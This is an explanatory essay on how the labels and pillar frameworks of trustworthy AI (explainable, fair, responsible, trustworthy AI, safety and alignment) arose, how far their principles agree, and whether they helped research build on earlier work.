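# Whether Pillar Frameworks and Field Rebrandings in Trustworthy AI Produced Cumulative Research

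## What is cumulative research, and what can a new label do to it?

Trustworthy AI is a broad name for research on making artificial intelligence systems understandable, fair, safe or controllable. Since about 2014, researchers, companies and governments have also grouped this research under explainable AI (XAI), fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT, later FAccT), responsible AI, and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good. Each name came with documents that divide the subject into pillars, principles or dimensions. These names and documents may have helped researchers build on one another's work. They may also have scattered that work among groups with different vocabularies, or made little difference.

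Some studies would fit almost any of the labels. Ahmad, Obidallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinspired hybrid optimisation and deep belief neural networks*, trained a neural network to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients. They then used SHAP, a method for measuring how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of disease with no information about a patient, 30% with only blood pressure, 20% with only age, and 50% with both. Blood pressure raises the prediction by 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 25. Age's share is 15 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the 40-point rise from 10% to 50%. In the kidney model, the specific gravity of urine had the largest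 share, followed by hypertension.

Ahmad and colleagues list "Explainable AI" among their keywords, and later present the same SHAP analysis as fitting both the World Health Organization's definition of trustworthy AI and a nephrology society's statement on responsible AI. Nguycharoen (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning System for Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease*, ran SHAP on a different set of kidney patients and chose both "Explainable AI" and "Responsible AI" as keywords. A review titled *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) also covers Shapley values, which are calculated the same way whether the work is labelled explainable, responsible or trustworthy AI.

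A name like these is an umbrella label, which groups many separate research problems under one broad name. A pillar framework is a document that divides an umbrella label into a list of principles, requirements or dimensions. Rebranding means taking up a new label for work that largely keeps the same methods or aims. For example, *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes a deliberate move in the 2010s to present modern machine learning as "artificial intelligence". A definition, method or benchmark is adopted when people other than its authors use it. Citation is weaker evidence than adoption, since a researcher can cite SHAP in a literature review without ever running it.

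### Five tests of accumulation

Research is cumulative when later work reuses, tests, corrects or replaces earlier work. This definition is hard to check, so the following five tests are more specific. A field can pass only some of them.

1. Researchers share definitions. Personality psychologists once worked with "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence", "self-control" and a string of similar traits, which later researchers folded into one trait, conscientiousness. As Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, in *Read My Lips*, recount, other psychologists could then ask whether conscientiousness goes with better performance at work, and in 1991 two of them found that it did across all the jobs they examined.

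2. Researchers compare new methods with old ones on common tests. Nguycharoen's model used the same 491 patients as an earlier study. It caught 88% of the patients who went on to develop the disease, against 79% for the earlier model, but it correctly cleared only 64% of the healthy ones, against 85%. A hospital could choose between the two on that basis. The comparison table in Ahmad and colleagues is much less useful. Four of the five rival models have higher accuracy than theirs, but the authors note that the higher figures often come from larger or different datasets, so the ranking means little in either direction.

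3. Other people reuse results or correct them. In the early 2000s palaeontologists dug up what seemed to be a new dinosaur and named it *Dracorex hogwartsia*, after the school in the Harry Potter books. Later analysis of the fossils, as Bowling and colleagues tell it, showed a juvenile of a known dinosaur, *Pachycephalosaurus*.

4. People outside the group that made a tool adopt it. Both kidney studies had too few patients in one of their two classes, and both dealt with this by using versions of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones. Neither team invented it.

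5. Researchers retire methods and ideas that fail. Chemists once explained burning by an element they called phlogiston and dropped it when the oxygen theory did better. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, note that chemists have discarded more proposed elements than the 118 now in the periodic table.

Passing the fourth test does not prove that a tool is good, because a flawed tool can become widely used, especially when it is free and easy to run. Only the second, third and fifth tests would reveal its flaws.

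### How umbrella labels rise and fall

Researchers in other fields have seen broad concepts gain and lose popularity. Hirsch and Levin (1999), in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, traced the history of "organizational effectiveness", a concept once at the forefront of research on organisations. They call it an umbrella construct, meaning a broad concept that people use to cover and account for a diverse set of phenomena.

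In Hirsch and Levin's model, a concept first generates excitement, as researchers with a broad perspective (the "umbrella advocates") gather varied work under it. Researchers with a narrower perspective (the "validity police") then ask whether the concept refers to any single thing. For example, a firm can make good profits and lose half its staff every year, so whether it is effective depends on what one chooses to measure. In the third stage, "tidying up with typologies", people try to rescue the concept by sorting it into kinds. After that, it may become coherent, stay permanently controversial, or collapse.

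"Organizational effectiveness" collapsed as an umbrella term, but research on its components continued to thrive, and Hirsch and Levin report some evidence that a nearly identical term, organizational "performance", replaced it. Counting papers by label would have shown a decline in "organizational effectiveness" while the underlying research was doing well, and could have made "performance" look like a new field when it was mostly a new name.

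Hirsch and Levin also propose that umbrellas arise most often in fields without a theoretical consensus, that serious challenges to their validity are inevitable, and that umbrellas are more vulnerable to those challenges when practitioners don't support them. If the last point applies to AI, a label backed by companies and regulators could last a long time even if researchers never made it coherent. Responsible AI has such backing. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, describes wide use of the term in industry, research and policy, and considerable overlap with "Ethical AI". The paper is a review that tries to clarify what the term means, so it looks a lot like an example of the tidying-up stage.

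Still, Hirsch and Levin built their model from one main case and extended it to other concepts in the study of organisations. The model is a good source of hypotheses about AI research, but it doesn't provide evidence for them.

### Jingle and jangle

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. *A typology of validity* lists four contributors to it. Content validity is whether the questions cover the concept, and face validity is whether they look right for it. Researchers check both before collecting data. The other two need data. Convergent validity requires that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity requires that measures of different things give different results.

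Psychologists have names for two mistakes that labels can cause. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* gives Kelley's example, "intelligence" and "achievement". Wulff and Mata give newer examples of both fallacies. Two personality scales are both called "orderliness", but one contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", and a spontaneous person may well be tidy. The statement "I finish whatever I begin" can be used to measure either "grit" or "conscientiousness".

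In AI research, according to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), work on fairness often borrowed "disparate impact", a term from a complex legal doctrine, as a name for simple equations about statistical parity. A lawyer and a programmer could agree that a system has no disparate impact and mean different things by it. Benchmark names carry a similar risk. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, which produced headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". AI systems have become far more capable since then, but a score on a test with "reading" in its name still can't establish by itself that the test measures reading.

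Jangle is the easier of the two to catch, because researchers can give both questionnaires to the same people and check whether the scores correlate. But measurement error lowers the correlation they observe, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. Two questionnaires that measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, will therefore correlate at 0.8 instead of 1, and an eager researcher can mistake the gap for evidence of a new trait. Bowling and colleagues think this happens often.

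Jingle gets less attention than jangle. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that organisational psychologists have concentrated on redundancy partly because their statistical tools are good at finding it, and that they now treat real differences as clutter. Both errors make it harder for research to accumulate. The psychologist Jack Block, in a 1995 passage reproduced in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020), complained that jingle suggests agreements that do not exist, while jangle leads people to reinvent old constructs under new labels.

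### One vocabulary or several?

Bowling and colleagues come close to arguing that industrial and organizational psychology should settle on one set of terms and enforce it. The number of constructs in the field has more than doubled since 2013, and they want a temporary moratorium on new ones. They argue that redundant constructs make it harder for researchers to build on each other's work and for practitioners to use it. They also doubt that the problem will correct itself, because a paper that introduces a construct can collect hundreds or thousands of citations, while a paper showing that the construct is redundant mostly annoys colleagues.

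There is also a decent case for allowing new labels, and some of it comes from the same article. Conscientiousness emerged from decades of overlapping traits, which helped researchers find what those traits had in common. When psychologists who studied aggression at work added "abusive supervision" to the older idea of interpersonal conflict, they began to ask whether it matters that the aggressor is the boss. A moratorium on new labels at the wrong time would have prevented both developments.

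Similar words can also refer to things that should be kept distinct. Wulff and Mata give the example of the feeling of stress and the body's cortisol response, which are close in meaning but may be distinct in theory. They add that decisions about which constructs to keep are rarely neutral, since they reflect the priorities of particular groups. Competition between overlapping terms also seldom produces a clear winner because, as *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* explains, each term usually has some evidence in its favour. One alternative it suggests is to organise research around a problem instead of a theory.

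The AI labels do differ in emphasis. Responsible AI stresses the duties of the people and organisations that build and use a system, whereas trustworthy AI stresses properties the system should have. A SHAP plot may help with those properties, but it can't settle who is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

Having several labels for one method is probably less harmful than having one label for different measures. The kidney papers use different keywords, but they all mention SHAP, so anyone who searches for that term will find them. When two papers measure "fairness" with different equations, finding both does not make their results comparable.

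### The comparison nobody can make

A new label might consolidate research by helping researchers who had worked separately find one another, agree on definitions and start using the same tests. It might instead fragment research by creating new venues and vocabularies that cut people off from earlier work on the same problem. Or it might have no effect beyond changing the keywords researchers use.

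To tell which of these happened, we would need to compare accumulation in the field with the label to accumulation in the same field over the same years without it, but the second case never occurred.

Comparing a field before and after a label arrives is a poor way to measure the label's effect, because other things change at the same time. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* traces the rebranding of machine learning as AI to the success of neural networks on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and their uptake by Silicon Valley companies. Any growth in research afterwards could be due to the technical success, the companies' money or the name. People can also attach a fashionable label to work that is already growing, or the label and the work may share a cause. Bowling and colleagues point out that around the year 2000 several teams introduced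 overlapping concepts of workplace aggression, and suggest that a wider cultural shift may have prompted them all.

The same difficulty arises with a single paper. Besides running SHAP, Nguycharoen checked the kidney model for gender bias and tested it on potentially dangerous cases. The idea of responsible AI may have prompted those checks, which would be a real effect of a label on method, but any careful researcher building a medical screening tool might have made them anyway.

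There is partial evidence of what a label caused. If a definition or method is older than a label, the label did not produce it, though it may have helped it spread. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953, so none of the AI labels produced the idea behind SHAP. The XAI label may have helped SHAP spread into kidney research, but we can't tell from the dates alone. If two lines of work share a label and only one accumulates, the label alone can't explain the difference. Sometimes there is a record of a researcher taking a definition or test directly from a framework, which is about the strongest evidence of a causal link available on this subject.

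## Where did the labels come from, and who adopted them?

The labels overlapped in time rather than replacing one another. In 2018, researchers held the first full conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Google and Microsoft released guidelines for responsible AI, the Alignment Forum website opened, and a group of experts working for the European Commission circulated a draft on trustworthy AI. Explainable AI was already popular by then. In 2019, the G20 countries endorsed "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which uses two of the labels.

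A label may catch on long after it is coined. "Explainable AI" and "value alignment" had both appeared in print by 2004, but then attracted little interest for about ten years.

| Label | First use | Sponsors and promoters | Main venue | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2004; popular after 2016 | DARPA | Workshops; a dedicated conference since 2023 | Common keyword |
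| FAT, now FAccT | 2014 | Academics; Association for Computing Machinery | FAccT conference | Active conference |
| Responsible AI | 2017, as a company banner | AI companies, consulting firms, UK research funders | Company guidelines; AI ethics conferences | Still funded; several companies have closed their teams |
| Trustworthy AI | 2018 draft, 2019 guidelines | European Commission, OECD | Policy documents and technical standards | In use in policy and research |
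| AI safety | Common from about 2015 | Private donors, AI companies, governments | Workshops; government institutes | In use, but gone from the names of the UK and US institutes |
| Alignment | 2002; common from 2018 | MIRI, then AI companies | Alignment Forum; a track at the AAAI conference | Mainstream |

### Explainable AI

Getting an explanation from an AI program used to be fairly easy. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, ran on if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. A doctor using MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could ask to see the rule behind any of its questions. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language people could read.

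Expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s because much of what specialists know is hard to write down as rules. Neural networks work without such rules, so they have none to display. By 1992, Craven and Shavlik were working on ways to visualize what a network had learned.

The abbreviation "XAI" dates from 2004, when van Lent and colleagues used it for a system that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled soldiers in a military training game. It became popular only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it as the name of a funding programme in 2016. Van Lent's team had to explain hand-written software, whereas DARPA wanted explanations of models that had learned from data and that even their developers couldn't explain. Companies soon had a legal reason to want such explanations too, because many readers of the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law in force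 since 2018, interpreted it as granting a "right of explanation".

So an old name was revived for a new problem, under a new sponsor. People also applied it to work that had developed independently of it. Schwalbe and Finzel list layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the parts of the input that produced it, among the methods for carrying out DARPA's goals. Bach and colleagues published that method in 2015, before the programme existed.

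### Fairness, accountability and transparency

This label began as the title of a workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which first met in 2014 alongside a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers were concerned with models that help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Such models became notorious later, through a journalistic investigation of a criminal-sentencing tool in 2016, then a study of facial recognition and news reports about a recruiting system in 2018. This publicity can't have created the label, but it probably helped the label spread.

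In 2018 the subject got its own conference, FAT*, which the Association for Computing Machinery took on the following year. Lawyers had already worked on discrimination for decades, so the problem was only partly new, but a law professor and a programmer studying the same sentencing tool could now send papers to the same conference and reach the same audience.

The conference has used the abbreviation FAccT in its proceedings since 2021. It stands for the same three words as the old abbreviation, and the same professional society runs the conference. The renaming brought no new problem, audience or sponsor, but anyone who searched only for "FAT*" would conclude that the field ended in 2020.

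### Responsible AI

People in science policy used the word "responsible" before anyone applied it to AI. Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing science that took shape in Europe between about 2011 and 2013. Its advocates wanted the public to have a say in a technology while researchers were still developing it. They asked researchers to anticipate consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include the people affected and respond to what they learned. According to Reyes-Cruz and colleagues, RRI became prominent through Horizon 2020, an EU research programme launched in 2014, and responsible AI is RRI applied to one technology.

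That account probably fits universities better than companies. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, date the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began to use it for research on making their products meet society's expectations. Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture all wrote lists of principles, such as fairness and privacy. A company can follow such a list without consulting the public, which would miss much of the point of RRI. Tollon and Vallor do find that researchers in both traditions often treat "responsible" as a property of the technology as well as of its makers. But this resemblance is much weaker evidence that responsible AI drew on RRI than a company document citing RRI would be.

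Companies could have called the same work "AI ethics", a term academics were already using. Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies didn't because ethics involves open questions, such as what justice is, that a company may not want to ask, while "responsible" can mean following the right process with the right checklist. This explanation seems plausible, but it is an inference from the words' connotations. Tollon and Vallor also cite a finding that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete steps to apply them.

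The label later attracted public money. In 2022 a British research council issued a funding call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", which led to BRAID, a six-year, £15.9 million programme that produced Tollon and Vallor's study. The link between label and research is documented in this case, since the funder chose the term and researchers applied under it. It is hard to know how much of that research they would have done anyway under the name of AI ethics. I would guess a lot of it, since the field already had journals, conferences and professors.

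Some of the original backers of "responsible AI" have since lost interest. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter disbanded responsible AI teams after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Researchers kept using the term, often without defining it. Five of the 12 literature reviews that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined gave no definition. The term marked a new sponsor and a new audience of managers and customers, but researchers in AI ethics and FAT/ML had already raised most of the problems on the companies' lists.

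### Trustworthy AI

In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. They circulated a draft that December, collected public comments, and published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The experts broadened the goal from ethical AI to trustworthy AI, which they said must be lawful, ethical and robust. The word "trustworthy" was already used in computing (Microsoft began a "Trustworthy Computing" campaign, mostly about security, in 2002), but no government had organised its AI policy around it.

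Other governments quickly took up the phrase. Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands used the EU's concept in their own AI policies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put "trustworthy" into its AI principles in May 2019, and by the end of 2020 a US executive order had the phrase in its title. It's hard to tell how many of them borrowed it from the EU, because the OECD's experts were drafting their text in the same months as the EU.

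The label's inventors had defined "trustworthy AI", but their definition spread less well than the phrase. The G20 ministers who endorsed trustworthy AI in 2019 referred to the OECD's principles and did not define the term. In 2021 the EU and the United States committed themselves to trustworthy AI in a joint statement, which cited the OECD even though the EU had its own guidelines. The label therefore started poorly on the test of shared definitions.

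The label "trustworthy AI" therefore brought in a powerful new sponsor and a new audience of legislators and standards committees, but it did not name a new technical problem. Tollon and Vallor also note a worry that policymakers conflate "trustworthy" with "responsible", and Reyes-Cruz and colleagues found academics using the two terms interchangeably.

### Friendly AI, AI safety and alignment

Researchers who feared that very capable AI might escape human control have changed their label more than once, partly on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing about "friendly AI" by 2001. The phrase suggested that the problem was only how to give a machine kind values, but MIRI also meant the engineering needed to make a powerful system pursue any chosen goal.

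"AI safety" became the usual term around 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for research under that name. It was broader and more respectable than earlier terms, since it covered self-driving cars that crash as well as machines that might wipe out humanity. That breadth helped win over mainstream researchers, but also meant that the term no longer referred specifically to the risk its promoters cared about most.

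The best dated history of the term "alignment" is a comment in an online discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Shapiro and Shachter used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, which had only 18 citations by the time of the comment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. Yudkowsky took up the term in 2015, and Paul Christiano used it in 2016 and later renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". A newsletter and the Alignment Forum followed in 2018. Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian published his popular book *The Alignment Problem*.

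Russell never used the word "alignment" consistently and came to prefer "the problem of control". One commenter concludes that nearly all current uses of "AI alignment" derive at least partly from MIRI.

Then language models gave the word "alignment" a commercial use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet and did not reliably follow instructions. The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains that a user who wanted a translation could type a list of fruits with their French names, end it with "apple", and expect GPT-3 to continue with "pomme". Further training made such models follow plain requests. AI researchers began to call this work alignment, and by the essay's account, a problem that many of them had dismissed became central to the field almost overnight.

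"Safety" and "alignment" have roughly swapped meanings. In 2016, a researcher who wanted to sound moderate would talk about safety, and alignment was the narrower term for keeping a superintelligent system from harming people. Ten years later, many researchers use "alignment" for the everyday work of making a chatbot do what its users ask, and some of them use "safety" for concerns about extinction. AAAI, one of the oldest AI conferences, ran a special track on alignment in 2026. The call for papers, which the blog post *Alignment* reproduces, lists reward modelling and the study of human preferences among the topics.

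Most of this history rests on the memories of participants, who disagree about whether "alignment" began as a rebranding of "safety". It looks like a rebranding at MIRI, whose aims stayed much the same, but not after 2020, when companies used the word for a different and more immediate problem. The older meaning survived alongside the newer one, so two researchers who both call a model "aligned" may disagree about whether anyone should trust it with real power.

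### Two institutes drop "safety"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both governments removed "safety" from the name in 2025. These name changes are easier to judge than the research labels because officials announced what they were changing.

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse, work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the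 start.

Critics saw a real shift. The AI Now Institute, a research group, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). Tollon and Vallor count the change among several retreats from responsible AI.

The institute's later record suggests more continuity than its critics expected. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025), which was a central concern of the old safety institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, and that safety nonprofits around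 the world use its evaluation tools. It still has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. The AI Security Institute's homepage still refers to "safe, secure and beneficial" AI and features a study of how chatbots persuade people, which fits "security" fairly loosely. The renaming mainly brought the institute closer to the police and defence departments.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists some familiar tasks for the centre, including voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre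 also stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But Lutnick also wanted it to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents this as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (2025) calls it a pivot from reducing long-term risk to innovation and global competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing programme, while Carvao's fits the rest of the list. Opposing foreign regulation is a diplomatic task and doesn't help researchers build on the centre's evaluations.

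By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The end of publication matters far more for cumulative research than either change of name, because nobody outside the centre can reuse or correct results they can't read.

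## What do the pillar frameworks contain, and how far do they agree?

Most pillar frameworks include fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and some form of transparency. They differ much more in what those terms cover, and few provide a way to check whether a system complies.

### Where the lists came from

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) drew its list of principles from six earlier documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration, which contained 47 principles in total. A committee of 12 experts compared these with the four traditional principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The four covered most of what the documents asked for, but not a demand, present in all six, that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone responsible for them. The committee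 therefore added a fifth principle, "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

The committee had no test for any of the five. It recommended that some organisation develop "agreed-upon metrics" for trustworthiness and publish the scores in an index that buyers could consult alongside the price.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), whose first draft drew more than 500 public comments, have more layers. The three components (lawful, ethical and robust) are at the top. Under "ethical" come four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The Commission's experts then turned the principles into seven requirements:

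- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: it is accurate and secure, with a fallback if something fails
- privacy and data governance: personal data are protected, and the data are of good quality
- transparency: people can trace and understand its decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias, and disabled people can use it
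- societal and environmental well-being: it benefits everyone, including future generations, and is sustainable
- accountability: auditors can examine it, and people it harms can seek redress

According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (2024), the seven have equal weight and the list is not exhaustive.

The experts behind the EU guidelines also wrote a list of questions for developers. Organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019, and the final version was published in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. However, it is a self-assessment, so it relies on companies to judge their own work.

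Both frameworks use the unusual word "explicability". Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi co-wrote *AI4People* and also sat on the EU's expert group. The later framework did reuse earlier work, but this is weak evidence of adoption, since some of the same people wrote both documents.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, after a series of workshops and public drafts. It sets out "characteristics" instead of principles or requirements. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) lists eight from NIST's online resource centre: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; privacy protection; control of harmful bias; explainability and interpretability; accountability and transparency; and responsible practice and use. The last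 is not in the framework document itself. The framework is voluntary. NIST wants organisations to measure the characteristics, but mostly lets them choose the metrics and decide how much risk to accept.

Academics have made lists by surveying research. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 works and sorted them into two taxonomies, one for machine learning in general and one for deep learning. The main division is between models that people can understand as they are, such as small decision trees, and "post-hoc" methods, such as SHAP, that explain an opaque model after training. The survey ends with a wider goal, responsible AI, which adds fairness, accountability and privacy to explainability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues provide no test either, and they say that general metrics for the quality of explanations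 remain an open challenge.

Díaz-Rodríguez and Francisco Herrera, who both worked on that survey, later wrote a framework for trustworthy AI with Coeckelbergh and other colleagues, *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They kept the EU's three components, which they call pillars, and its seven requirements. They added global ethical principles, the philosophy of AI ethics and risk-based regulation. Kowald, Scher and colleagues complain in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) that this and similar overviews concentrate on definitions and neglect evaluation.

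The meaning of "responsible AI" also changed between two papers that Del Ser and Herrera co-wrote. In the 2019 survey, it included explainability, fairness and privacy. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) puts explainability and fairness under trustworthy AI, and defines a responsible system by whether people can audit it and hold someone accountable for it. Someone who searched for "responsible AI" would find both papers and could easily commit the jingle fallacy of assuming that they are about the same thing because they use the same term.

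### Counting the principles

The best-known comparison of these documents is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They gathered 84 sets of guidelines by checking four websites that collect them, searching Google and following references, adding new ones until 23 April 2019. They tagged the text with 3,457 codes and grouped the 1,180 that concerned ethical principles into 11 principles.

Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. Jobin and colleagues see a convergence on these five, but they also found that the documents differ over what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, for instance, some issuers wanted companies to disclose source code, while others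 wanted them to disclose a system's limits or their investments in AI. The documents rarely define responsibility, and they assign it to different parties, including developers, designers, institutions and whole industries. Some also disagree about whether an AI system could be accountable.

The convergence may be weaker than the counts suggest, partly because the categories are broad. A document counts towards "transparency" if it mentions explainability, disclosure, communication or another of several terms, and "justice and fairness" includes accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision. A broad category will include more documents than a narrow one even if those documents have nothing specific in common.

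The other is that the documents are not independent. The sample includes both *AI4People* and the six documents that Floridi and colleagues condensed to make it. It also includes two editions of one engineering association's report and three annual reports from one research institute. Some of the agreement therefore comes from counting the same ideas more than once.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They merged two public collections of guidelines, removed duplicates and searched for more, giving 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Team members each read a share, and then one person reviewed all of it. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability were again among the most common, along with "reliability/safety/security/trustworthiness", which appeared in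 78% of the documents. Trustworthiness is one of four terms in the name of a single group here, whereas the EU guidelines use it as the name for the whole framework.

They also found that definitions varied. The Internet Society, a non-profit, connects fairness with AI that provides social and economic opportunities for all, while a New Zealand industry group takes it to mean that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A bank's loan model that treated every applicant alike but was only available to wealthy customers might meet the New Zealand group's definition but not the Internet Society's. Only 111 of the 200 documents define AI.

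Corrêa and colleagues released their dataset and code. They point out that earlier comparisons had not, so nobody could check the counts without redoing the work. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes a study by Thilo Hagendorff that found privacy in 82% of 22 guidelines, while Corrêa and colleagues describe the same study as finding it in 77% of 21. The two may have used different versions of the paper. An open dataset makes such discrepancies much easier to resolve, and it is probably the most useful thing the comparisons have given other researchers. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024), a sequel to *Worldwide AI ethics*, uses the earlier paper's 17 principles as the basis for assessing AI systems.

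*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these reviews and concluded that the EU's seven requirements match the most common principles, except responsibility. But it matched "societal and environmental wellbeing" to a category called "Humanity/Beneficence/Sustainability", and agreement is unsurprising when the categories are that broad.

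### Where does explainability belong?

The frameworks differ in where they place explainability. Floridi and colleagues made it half of a principle. The EU guidelines include it twice, in the principle of explicability and in the transparency requirement, which also covers keeping records and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" separately and groups transparency with accountability.

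Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, go further and argue that explainability is the foundation of every pillar of responsible AI, because explanations help people assess whether a system is fair, robust and safe. The argument has some merit, but a tool for inspecting a property is different from the property itself. A hospital can find out whether its kidney model misses more cases in women than in men by counting errors, without explaining the model. The argument is weakest for privacy. Baker and Xiang show that developers can combine explanation methods with privacy-protecting techniques, but this shows only that the two are compatible. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are more cautious and call for research on the risks of explaining models that use sensitive data.

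In yet another arrangement, *AI and Ethics* (2021) divides Australia's eight official AI principles into qualities engineers can build into software, such as reliability, and matters of governance, such as "transparency and explainability".

| Framework | Where explainability sits | Where transparency sits |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | Half of the principle of explicability | Another word for explicability |
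| EU guidelines | In the principle of explicability, then in the transparency requirement | A requirement of its own |
| NIST | A characteristic, with interpretability | With accountability |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A principle of responsible AI | A property of models that people can understand unaided |
| *AI and Ethics* | With transparency, as a matter of governance | With explainability |
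| Baker and Xiang | The foundation of every pillar | A pillar |

Some of these arrangements lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a hospital runs SHAP on a neural network and shows doctors the results. Under the EU guidelines, this makes the system more transparent. Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definitions, the network is explainable but still not transparent, because nobody could understand it without SHAP. They also define explainability relative to an audience, so the same plot might explain the network to a statistician but not to a patient. This definition is sensible, but it means a model has no single level of explainability, and a study that doesn't name its audience is hard to compare with any other.

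The arrangement can also change a score. Imagine that an auditor makes three checks on the hospital's system:

1. Does each prediction come with an explanation?
2. Do patients know that the hospital is using AI?
3. Does a named person answer for mistakes?

The system passes only the first check. The auditor scores each heading by the share of its checks that the system passes, then averages these scores. Under the EU's headings, the first two checks belong to transparency (50%) and the third to accountability (0%), so the average is 25%. Under NIST's headings, the first check belongs to "explainable and interpretable" (100%) and the other two to "accountable and transparent" (0%), so the same system averages 50%, twice its score under the EU's headings.

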